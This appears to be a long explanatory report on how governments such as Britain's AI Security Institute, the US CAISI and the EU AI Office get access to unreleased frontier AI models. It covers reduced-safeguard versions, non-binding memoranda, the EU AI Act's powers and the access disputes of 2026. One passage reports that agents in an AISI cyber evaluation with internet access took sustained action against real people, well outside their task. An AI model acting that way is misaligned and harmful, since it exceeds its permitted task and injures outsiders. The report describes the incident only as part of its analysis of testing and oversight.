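# How foreign governments test unreleased AI models: access, security and law

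## What testing an unreleased model from abroad involves

Governments test the most capable AI models before release to find out whether they could help someone build a weapon, break into computer systems or do other serious harm. A handful of companies, most of them American, make these models, so a government elsewhere usually has to test a model it neither owns nor runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that does this work in Britain, has to form a judgement some weeks before launch, while the model is on an American company's servers and American law governs what the company may do with it. AISI has no legal power to make the company cooperate and relies on its goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The US government can also press the company to refuse, as it did in 2026.

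### Weights, access and safeguards

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run, alter and copy the model, so developers seldom hand them over. They usually give testers access through an application programming interface (API) instead. The tester sends requests over a network and gets answers back, while the weights stay with the developer. API access is cheap and quick to set up, but the tester has to rely on the developer for a good deal, including the assurance that the model being tested is the one that will go on sale.

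Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. A tester who wants to know whether the finished product is safe for public use tests the safeguards too, by attacking them as a criminal would. But safeguards make it harder to measure what the model is able to do, because a refusal looks much the same whether the model lacks the ability to help or the safeguards prevented it from helping. The underlying ability still matters because users may find a way round the safeguards after launch, and a thief with the weights can train them out.

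So testers ask for a reduced-safeguard version, a copy with some or all of these protections removed. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a paper from the AI Security Institute's first years, asks for a "helpful only" version alongside the one meant for launch. It also asks for a way to switch safeguards on and off, and for the means to fine-tune the model, or train it further on the testers' own examples.

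The tests range from quick to laborious. AISI runs automated question sets, which a second model grades against experts' marking guides. It also gives agents (models that use software tools and work through many steps alone) tasks such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Experts in a field try to get harmful help from the model, and in the slowest kind of study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search. All of these can understate what a model can do. AISI conceded that it had a long way to go before it could say it was getting as much out of a model as a determined attacker might. A result is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, which is likely to be lower when testers have less access.

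### Who is involved, and what each of them fears

The developer has the most to lose from theft. Every extra copy of the weights, and every extra account with access to a model without its safeguards, gives a thief another way in. A foreign tester can fairly reply that the developer's own premises are not so safe either. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that the companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

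Developers also fear delay. AISI estimated early on that a light, automated round of testing takes one to two weeks, including the report, and that the most thorough kind takes several weeks. If two governments test one after the other, the total delay is longer, and a competitor may launch in the meantime.

The cloud host is the company whose data centre runs the model. It may be the developer itself, as with Google, or a supplier such as Amazon Web Services. The host has little stake in the result of a test, but its hardware and staff handle the model's weights and it would share the blame for a breach. It therefore has reason to be wary of giving a foreign government's people unusual access to its machines.

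The home government, whose law binds the developer, worries that early access will give a foreign government an advantage. A model that is good at finding security holes will find them in the home country's systems as well as everyone else's, and whoever has it first can patch or attack first. The home government also has commercial concerns. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes the American testing body housed at NIST, lists among that body's duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Washington could see a British finding that an American model is dangerous as the first step towards such regulation.

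A foreign tester has to protect its test questions. If the developer logs them, they may end up in training data, deliberately or by accident, and the next model will then score well because it was trained on them. Questions about biological weapons also reveal something about what a government knows and where it feels vulnerable. AISI has asked developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests. AISI also has no legal power, so it depends on developers' goodwill and has an incentive to be agreeable, which is a reason to read its published findings with some caution.

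Few governments employ enough chemists, virologists and hackers, so they hire contractors, who may also work for the developer. Each contractor adds to the number of people who know that a model exists and where it is weak. To limit this, AISI uses named access lists and gives each company and each pre-launch test a code name. Contractors, in turn, do not want to be blamed for a leak or an accident just because they cannot prove they did not cause it.

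The test itself can cause harm, which should worry everyone involved. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. Staff had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor runs in real time. It was ready to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

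### The testing bodies

AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. The British government said at the outset that AISI would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, a law firm's account of the founding. AISI does not offer a "pass" that a developer could claim for a model.

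The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name fits the Trump administration's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", described in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). The agreements it announced with developers up to May 2026 predate this change and use the name CAISI.

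The European AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it has a statutory basis for its requests for access.

The developer is usually American and the tester is not, but the roles can reverse. In May 2026 CAISI announced an agreement with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. When American officials test a model built by DeepMind's London staff, they are in a sense the foreigners. However, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* includes DeepMind among "leading U.S. AI labs", presumably because Google owns it. A model can therefore have two plausible home governments, and a tester should find out early which one considers itself in charge.

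CAISI's work on Chinese models raises none of these difficulties. It needed nobody's permission to assess GLM-5.2 because the developer, Z.ai, had already published the weights.

### From Bletchley to the disputes of 2026

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 2 November 2023, governments claimed a role in testing AI models. The UK government presented the outcome as a move away from leaving the safety of these models solely to the companies. Its document, *Safety Testing* (2023), is a chair's statement, which is the host's summary of what participants had recognised. It has no signatures and creates no legally enforceable obligations, although news reports described it as an agreement with signatories.

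Ten countries and the European Union took part in the testing session. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ten companies also took part: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the broader Bletchley Declaration a day earlier but did not take part in the session.

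They agreed that testing should happen both before and after deployment and should look for capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society at large. Governments said they would build their own testing capacity and work towards shared standards. The text has little on testing by foreign governments. Governments recognised a role for themselves in ensuring that outside evaluation takes place for models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". They planned to share the outcomes, where they could do so safely, with countries where the model would be deployed. Read literally, this means the United States would test American models and Britain would receive the results. The text also preserves governments' responsibility to protect their own citizens where a model is in use, which gives a foreign government a reason to want its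 own test but no right to conduct one.

British practice soon went further than the text. Developers voluntarily let AISI test their models before release, and AISI has signed memoranda of understanding (statements of intent that courts usually cannot enforce) with some of them. The American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The two institutes also jointly tested a model before its launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. In these years, developers and institutes mostly arranged access between themselves.

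In 2026, testing unreleased models from abroad became a matter between states. Ticong (2026) reported on 1 July, in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, that a US export order in June had cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models until the White House cleared the models after a security review. In early September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to AISI. Two weeks later, Stan (2026) gave a fuller explanation in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reporting that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from AISI until American officials had tested them.

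The White House then changed its mind. British newspapers reported the reversal on 11 October, and the news spread more widely through a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher, drawing on The Telegraph, attributes the change to lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. If that is right, the two governments settled the matter between them while AISI and the developers waited for the result. Relations between the testing bodies seem to have held up better. They carried out a joint exercise during 2026, and the day after the reversal became public, AISI named its American counterpart as a partner in its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

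### The decisions a tester has to take

Anyone setting up such a test has to settle the points below, in roughly this order, and will have to revisit some of them. For instance, if the home government refuses a licence at the fourth step, the tester has to go back to the second step and ask for less.

1. On what footing to ask for access. A voluntary arrangement, a memorandum and a statute differ mainly in what the tester can do when the developer declines, or stops halfway.
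2. What question the test has to answer, and how much access that takes. Ordinary API access may be enough to check the safeguards on a finished product. To measure what the model can do without them, the tester needs a reduced-safeguard version and perhaps fine-tuning.
3. Where the model will run: on the developer's servers, in a secure enclave (an isolated computing environment that hides its contents from operator and user alike), or on the tester's own machines.
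4. Whether the home government has to license any of this. The answer can turn on what crosses the border and on the nationality of the people at the keyboard.
5. When to test, and whether to go before, after or alongside the home government. The tester should fix the number of weeks here as well, since a launch date will otherwise fix it for them.
6. Who may know about the test and its findings, and which staff need security clearance.
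7. What the developer may see and keep of the questions, and what the tester may keep of the developer's secrets.
8. Who pays if the test harms someone, and who has the authority to stop it while it is running.
9. Who receives the report, and by what date. A finding that arrives after launch may still be useful to the police or the health service, but the developer can no longer act on it before the public has the model.

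## What the published agreements promise and leave out

Most foreign testing has relied on memoranda of understanding. Britain has published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The United States has announced agreements with five companies, and several governments have signed memoranda with one another. These documents contain very few terms for the tests themselves. Only one of the three British memoranda includes access to models, and none mentions unreleased models.

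### Memoranda and contracts

Under English law, an agreement is a contract if each side gives something in return for what it gets and both intend the agreement to be legally binding. If one side breaks a contract, the other can ask a court for compensation or, occasionally, for an order that the promise be carried out. The parties to a memorandum of understanding usually don't intend it to be binding, in which case neither can sue if the other breaks it. A court would look at the wording, not just the title, to decide whether a memorandum is binding. It would be unlikely to enforce the three British memoranda with developers, because they all include a statement that they are voluntary and not legally binding.

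All three are also "without prejudice" to any binding agreements, so they don't change any contract between the same parties. Such contracts may well exist. Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026 that AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The published memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic don't promise this early access, so the terms are presumably in other documents, perhaps confidentiality agreements or letters between staff. An outsider cannot tell whether a court would enforce any of those documents.

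A public pledge is weaker still. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* on 30 September 2026 that six companies had signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, covering independent audits and internal controls. A company that breaks this "morally binding" promise risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but not a lawsuit over the promise itself.

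### Britain's memoranda with developers

Anthropic's memorandum came first, signed on 13 February 2025 by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Peter Kyle, then secretary of state at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Most of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) concerns public services, supply chains and start-ups. Only one sentence covers AISI, under which the two sides are to continue joint research into what AI systems can do, what security risks they pose and how to reduce them. That sentence does not commit Anthropic to supply any model, released or unreleased. The only data Anthropic offers by name is its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models at work. The memorandum has no end date and no procedure for ending it.

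Yet AISI was already testing Anthropic's models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* quotes a post in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had worked with AISI on a pre-deployment test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released in June 2024, about eight months before the memorandum. The memorandum, which has no access clause, is therefore poor evidence of whether AISI had access or what access it was entitled to.

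DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 21 July, has a section on "technical information exchange" in which the parties commit to collaborate on understanding and reducing security risks. This collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research and work on safeguards, but OpenAI could decline all three without departing from the text. The memorandum comes closest to addressing unreleased models in its section on infrastructure, where the parties may work to strengthen Britain's ability to train, evaluate and deploy "next-generation models". That seems to refer to British computing capacity rather than early access. This memorandum also has no end date, and the published version does not name the signatories. According to OpenAI (2025), they were Kyle and the company's chief executive,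 Sam Altman.

The Google DeepMind memorandum of December 2025 is the most useful of the three to a tester. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company is to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It also agrees to exchange information about frontier capabilities, including signs that AI progress is speeding up, economic effects and new security risks. The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about the end of 2028.

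In the access clause, "priority" could mean ahead of the public, other researchers or other governments. A "frontier model" may already be on sale, so Google could honour the clause without ever sending AISI anything before launch. The memorandum has no procedure for leaving early, but it is non-binding, so either side can simply stop. Demis Hassabis signed as head of a London laboratory, but the party to the memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, so a British tester is dealing with an American company here too.

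On the same day, AISI and Google DeepMind announced a separate memorandum on research. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared access to "data and ideas", joint publications and work between the two teams, while Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, list access to Google's "proprietary models, data and ideas". Neither account makes clear whether any of those models are unreleased. Isaac and Larter add that Google DeepMind has tested its most capable models with AISI since the institute opened in November 2023, so here too testing began before the memorandum.

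Other countries have obtained less. Japan's AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. The institute's summary, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), describes an exchange of information and best practice on how companies evaluate their models, which could take place without the institute having access to a model. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, published in full by the Australian Government (2026), provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with its AI Safety Institute. The memorandum is not intended to have legal effect, though the parties may make separate arrangements for specific work.

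Anthropic's announcement of its Australian deal promised more than the signed text does. In the announcement, Anthropic said it would share findings on emerging capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The signed text doesn't mention evaluations, although its term "collaborations" is broad enough to include them. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reported that the deal mirrors Anthropic's arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. The public record doesn't support this, because only the American arrangement is described as giving access to new models. A tester who wants the same access as the Americans should request it explicitly.

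### The American agreements

The American agreements are much clearer about unreleased models, but the government has published only announcements of them. According to NIST's August 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The announcement also covers joint research on evaluating capabilities and reducing risks. It leaves out how long before release the institute would receive a model, which models count as "major" and what happens if it does not receive one. The terms renegotiated since then are not public.

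NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026 covers the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By that date, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements provide for research and for evaluating models before and after release, and they support testing in classified environments. Developers "frequently" supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from across the US government may take part in the testing through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

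A foreign tester can use the announcement as evidence of what developers are willing to give a government, but it is weaker evidence of what they have promised. The word "frequently" describes a common practice rather than a commitment, and the Australian case shows that an announcement can go further than the text it is based on. The announcement also does not make clear whether any of these agreements is legally binding.

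The two announcements also differ on the British institute's role. In 2024 the American institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on safety improvements "in close collaboration" with its British partners. The 2026 announcement has no equivalent sentence, though the two institutes may have continued the practice without a public American statement.

### Whether one institute can pass a model or its results to another

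If one institute could share what a developer gave it, a country without its own agreement could get that material from a country that has one. The intergovernmental texts offer little support for such sharing.

Britain and the United States signed their memorandum on 1 April 2024. Only an official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), is public. According to the summary, the two countries' AI safety institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Choosing a public model avoided the difficulty of testing unreleased models, since anyone may test a public one. The institutes also intend to share information across all their activities, but "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

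The last two words of that phrase matter most here. Suppose AISI tests an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement with the developer and finds that the model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The memorandum gives AISI no permission to tell CAISI. AISI would have to check its agreement with the developer and, if that forbids disclosure, ask the developer to consent.

Access is even harder to pass on. A developer that gives AISI an account on its servers decides who may use the account and can close it at any time. The developer is not a party to the memorandum between the governments, so the memorandum cannot oblige it to admit a second institute. When the British and American institutes tested an unreleased model together, the developer must at least have allowed it.

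Later texts have not changed this. Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* (2025), which sets out the deal, has a clause under which CAISI and AISI are to work as partners towards best practice in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. A British secondee at CAISI might see an unreleased American model, but would presumably have to keep CAISI's secrets. The deal has no clause on models or results that developers supply. It is not binding, and it takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal, so a dispute over tariffs could in principle hold up cooperation between the institutes.

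The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes a plan for Australia and Britain to share information and expertise on emerging capabilities and testing practice, and to do joint research. The Australian institute was still being set up at the time. "Information" could include test results, but nothing in the overview allows AISI to pass on what it learned in confidence.

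Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, two days after news broke that Washington had dropped its objection to British testing. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) contains the most practical detail on sharing. It says the two countries will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", referring to the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. A secure channel gives AISI a way to send a sensitive finding, but AISI still needs the right to send it. The partners will also explore coordinated evaluations, but each would need the developer's agreement to take part.

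The table compares the agreements. Where only a summary or announcement is public, the last column lists what that document leaves out, though the full text may contain more.

| Agreement | Date | Status | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Anthropic | Signed 13 February 2025 | Not binding; no end date | Full text | Any model access |
| UK–OpenAI | Published 21 July 2025 | Not binding; no end date | Full text | Any model access; firm commitments to share information |
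| UK–Google DeepMind | Published 11 December 2025 | Not binding; 36 months | Full text | Unreleased models; the meaning of "priority" |
| AISI–Google DeepMind, on research | Announced 11 December 2025 | Memorandum; legal force not stated | Announcements by both sides | Which models, and whether before release |
| US–Anthropic and US–OpenAI | Announced 29 August 2024; since renegotiated | Memoranda; legal force not stated | Announcement | Notice, length and level of access; the new terms |
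| US–Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Announced 5 May 2026 | Agreements; legal force not stated | Announcement | Notice and length of access; any role for foreign institutes |
| Japan–Anthropic | Signed 29 October 2025 | Memorandum of cooperation | Summary | Any model access |
| Australia–Anthropic | Signed 1 April 2026 | No legal effect; no end date | Full text | Any model access; joint evaluations |
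| UK–US, on AI safety | Signed 1 April 2024 | Memorandum; a statement of intentions | Official summary | Joint tests of unreleased models |
| UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal | Signed 18 September 2025 | Not binding; 180 days' notice if no agreed end date | Full text | Model access; developers' results |
| Australia–UK | Published 25 May 2026 | Memorandum; legal force not stated | Overview | Passing on access or developers' results |
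| UK–Canada | Renewed 13 October 2026 | Partnership; legal force not stated | News release | Passing on access or developers' results |

### Clauses a working agreement needs

None of these public texts contains enough detail to plan a test. Someone drafting an access agreement would have to add at least the following, along with terms on secrecy, publication and indemnity.

- Which models it covers. "Frontier models" is too loose. The definition should include models the developer has not released, major updates to old ones and, if the tester can get it, models the developer uses only internally.
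- Minimum notice. A developer that gives two weeks' notice has in effect chosen AISI's light, automated round of tests.
- Days of access. The count should start when the tester's account works, and stop if the service fails or the developer replaces the model.
- Level of access. The agreement should specify whether the tester gets a reduced-safeguard version, whether it may fine-tune the model and how many requests it may send. A tester with a low limit on requests can run out of them before it runs out of days.
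- Which version the tester receives. The developer should confirm that it will release the version AISI tested, or give AISI time with the new one.
- Technical help. Testers need a named engineer at the company who will answer during the test, since a wrongly configured model can look like an incapable one.
- Intervention by another government. If the home government asks for a delay, as the White House did in 2026, the developer should tell the tester at once, as far as the law allows.
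- Sharing with partners. The developer should agree beforehand which other institutes may see the results, and whether they may join the test.
- Refusal and interruption. The developer should have to give written reasons within a few days, signed by a senior executive, and offer a lower level of access in the meantime. The tester should be free to state publicly that it did not test the model.
- Ending the agreement. Each side should give notice, and tests already under way should finish. The British and American governments provided for 180 days' notice in their Prosperity Deal, while the published memoranda with developers have no notice period at all.

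One public American text does specify a notice period. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks developers to submit certain advanced models to federal agencies for voluntary review. It asks for 30 days' notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order serves American agencies and gives foreign testers nothing directly, but they could reasonably cite 30 days as a period a government has already asked for. The detailed framework may cover more of the list above. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

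Even a memorandum that includes every clause on the list can leave the tester without a remedy in court. To get one, the government needs a contract, and it has to offer something in return. The obvious thing to offer is government business. A department that buys a developer's models could make early access for AISI a condition of the purchase. The British memoranda keep such business separate, and under the one with Google DeepMind, taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for government work. Britain could still require access from every bidder in a tender, although a company might prefer to lose the sale.

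### The case for and against voluntary terms

Voluntary terms are quick to arrange. AISI took part in a test of an unreleased Claude model within its first eight months, and Britain didn't have to pass a law on such tests first. In October 2025 members of Parliament asked the government about making pre-deployment testing compulsory. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that AISI already tested models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested over 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary answers.

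Voluntary agreements may also produce deeper access. A company that has to comply with a law has reason to supply what the law specifies and have its lawyers check the rest. A company that wants to find its own weaknesses can let testers see far more. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily had AISI and CAISI evaluate their safeguards in 2025, and notes that AISI had drawn attention to the "deep system access" that developers provided. CAISI also receives models with reduced safeguards, which suggests that voluntary terms can produce deep access. This is probably the best argument for such terms, because a tester with a legal right to poor access may learn less than one a company invites in.

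Developers let AISI test thirty models, but outsiders don't know how many they kept back. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This discretion probably helps keep developers willing to take part, but it also means that Parliament cannot tell whether the voluntary system is working.

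The main objection to these agreements is that the developer can withdraw, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it did not share its Mythos model with AISI. This did not breach Anthropic's published memorandum, which promised nothing about access. A binding contract might have helped a little. It would not have protected AISI from an American law or export order, since contracts commonly excuse a party from doing what the law forbids. But the White House had only made a request, and a contractual duty to AISI would at least have given Anthropic a reason to refuse. A lawsuit would have been of little use, because a court was unlikely to decide it before the launch.

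After the White House gave way, Narayan said he was "very confident" of testing the latest models, but cautioned that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Two months earlier, he had told Reuters that he would look at regulation to force testing before deployment if needed, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

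The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since gone somewhat further. On 30 November 2026 he gave a parliamentary committee four principles for AI, one of which is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He suggested that these experts might work inside the companies' laboratories, which would give them a much closer view than AISI has so far secured through a memorandum. He presented the principles as the start of a conversation ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and did not commit to legislation.

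## Access required by statute

The European Union already has the kind of law that British ministers have only discussed. Its AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) dates the European Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to order a company to open a model for testing and to fine it for refusing. But the Act exempts most testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's power is weakest before release, when a government would most want to test the model.

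### From a request for documents to a fine

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, normally begins with informal talks and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The first formal step is a request for documents. *Article 91* lets the European Commission ask developers for the records the Act already requires them to keep, plus anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

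*Article 92* allows the European Commission to run its own evaluation of a model on two grounds. The Commission may check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only if the documents it obtained were insufficient. It may also investigate "systemic risks", which the Act associates with the most capable and influential models, without requesting documents first. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts is expected to trigger this kind of investigation but is not required. In both cases, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission can then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

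The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, defines those further means. Access may extend to the weights, the machines that host the model and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission may require the developer to switch off logging and may specify a connection speed. The developer must also remove technical limits that would seriously hinder the test. The regulation does not mention reduced-safeguard versions, but if employees have one, the Commission could ask for it as employee-level access. A developer might object that Article 92 names source code and not weights, and that an implementing regulation cannot add to the Act. The EU courts would have to settle that.

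The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they had a contract with one in the previous 12 months. Applying these criteria strictly would shrink the pool of qualified evaluators, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as already small. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto.

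A developer that refuses access, intentionally or through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the ceiling for refusing access at 1%, but the European Commission's text of *Article 101* has no lower ceiling for refusal. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and the whole process could easily take longer than the model stays on sale.

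The Commission has quicker remedies that affect sales directly. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect in 2026, did not change these powers. The Commission's online text of the Act marks amended passages, and none are in Articles 91, 92 or 101.

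So far the Commission is known to have used only its power to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered how developers protect their models from theft and what access they give outside evaluators, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relied on a Euractiv report. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents.

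There is no public sign of an Article 92 evaluation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that urged EU leaders in November to follow the information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The signatories presumably believed none of these had happened yet. Staffing may partly explain the apparent lack of evaluations, since the AI Office reportedly began enforcement with a team of 36.

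### What the Commission can demand before release

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. According to the Act's preamble, this exclusion is meant to avoid undermining research. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This overstates the Commission's power over models still in the laboratory, although the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

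A harder case is an unreleased model that the developer's staff use every day. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats this as an open question and explains how the Act could apply. "Putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for the developer's own use in the Union. Under the preamble, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) excludes models with systemic risk from it. On this view, the exclusion for testing and development ends when the developer's staff start to use the model for their work.

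This argument has two weaknesses. It relies heavily on the preamble, which can help a court interpret the Act but cannot override its articles. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and developers would say this exclusion covers most of their staff's use. Location also matters, because staff in a Paris office might be using the model "in the Union" but staff in San Francisco are not.

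According to the European Commission, the Act requires a company to notify the Commission if it knows it is building a model in the most advanced class, so the AI Office should learn of such a model before the public does. The AI Office can use that time to ask questions, but the notification does not oblige the developer to provide an account for testing.

The Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act, adds duties for developers. Signatories assess systemic risks over the model's whole life, including before release, and continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also report to the AI Office on how they have used the model, including to develop other models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, while Meta has not. The Commission therefore gets the developer's account of its own tests, which is useful but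 does not replace tests run by the Commission.

| State of the model | What the Commission can probably demand |
|---|---|
| In training or laboratory testing | Notification, if it is among the most advanced; no clear right to test it |
| Unreleased, but in regular use by the developer's staff | Access is arguable, especially if the staff are in the EU; no known case |
| Supplied to selected customers in the EU | Probably everything, since a limited release can still place a model on the market |
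| On general sale in the EU | Documents, access for evaluation and corrective measures |

The AI Office appears to want more than this. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invited experts to a January workshop on "embedded evaluations", which would give independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer over a long period, possibly including models that only its staff can use. The workshop will not create a power to require such access, but developers that want good relations with the AI Office may agree to it.

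### ENISA's five-month wait for Mythos

The EU's attempt to get access to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026 shows that a statute helps little before its powers take effect. Anthropic announced the model in April and limited it to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security holes. AISI was among the first testers outside the United States, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was not selected.

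European politicians publicly pressed Anthropic. Thirty members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access, and a parliamentary committee invited the company to a hearing, but it declined because of short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the AI Office would ensure access "if needed" once it had its powers in August.

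Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco in late May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that within days the company had decided to let ENISA into Project Glasswing, its programme for early users of Mythos. The two sides still had to agree on terms. They discussed how the EU would keep the model secure and, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European bodies used the model. Testers should expect a developer to ask for something in return for access, and should decide beforehand what they will allow.

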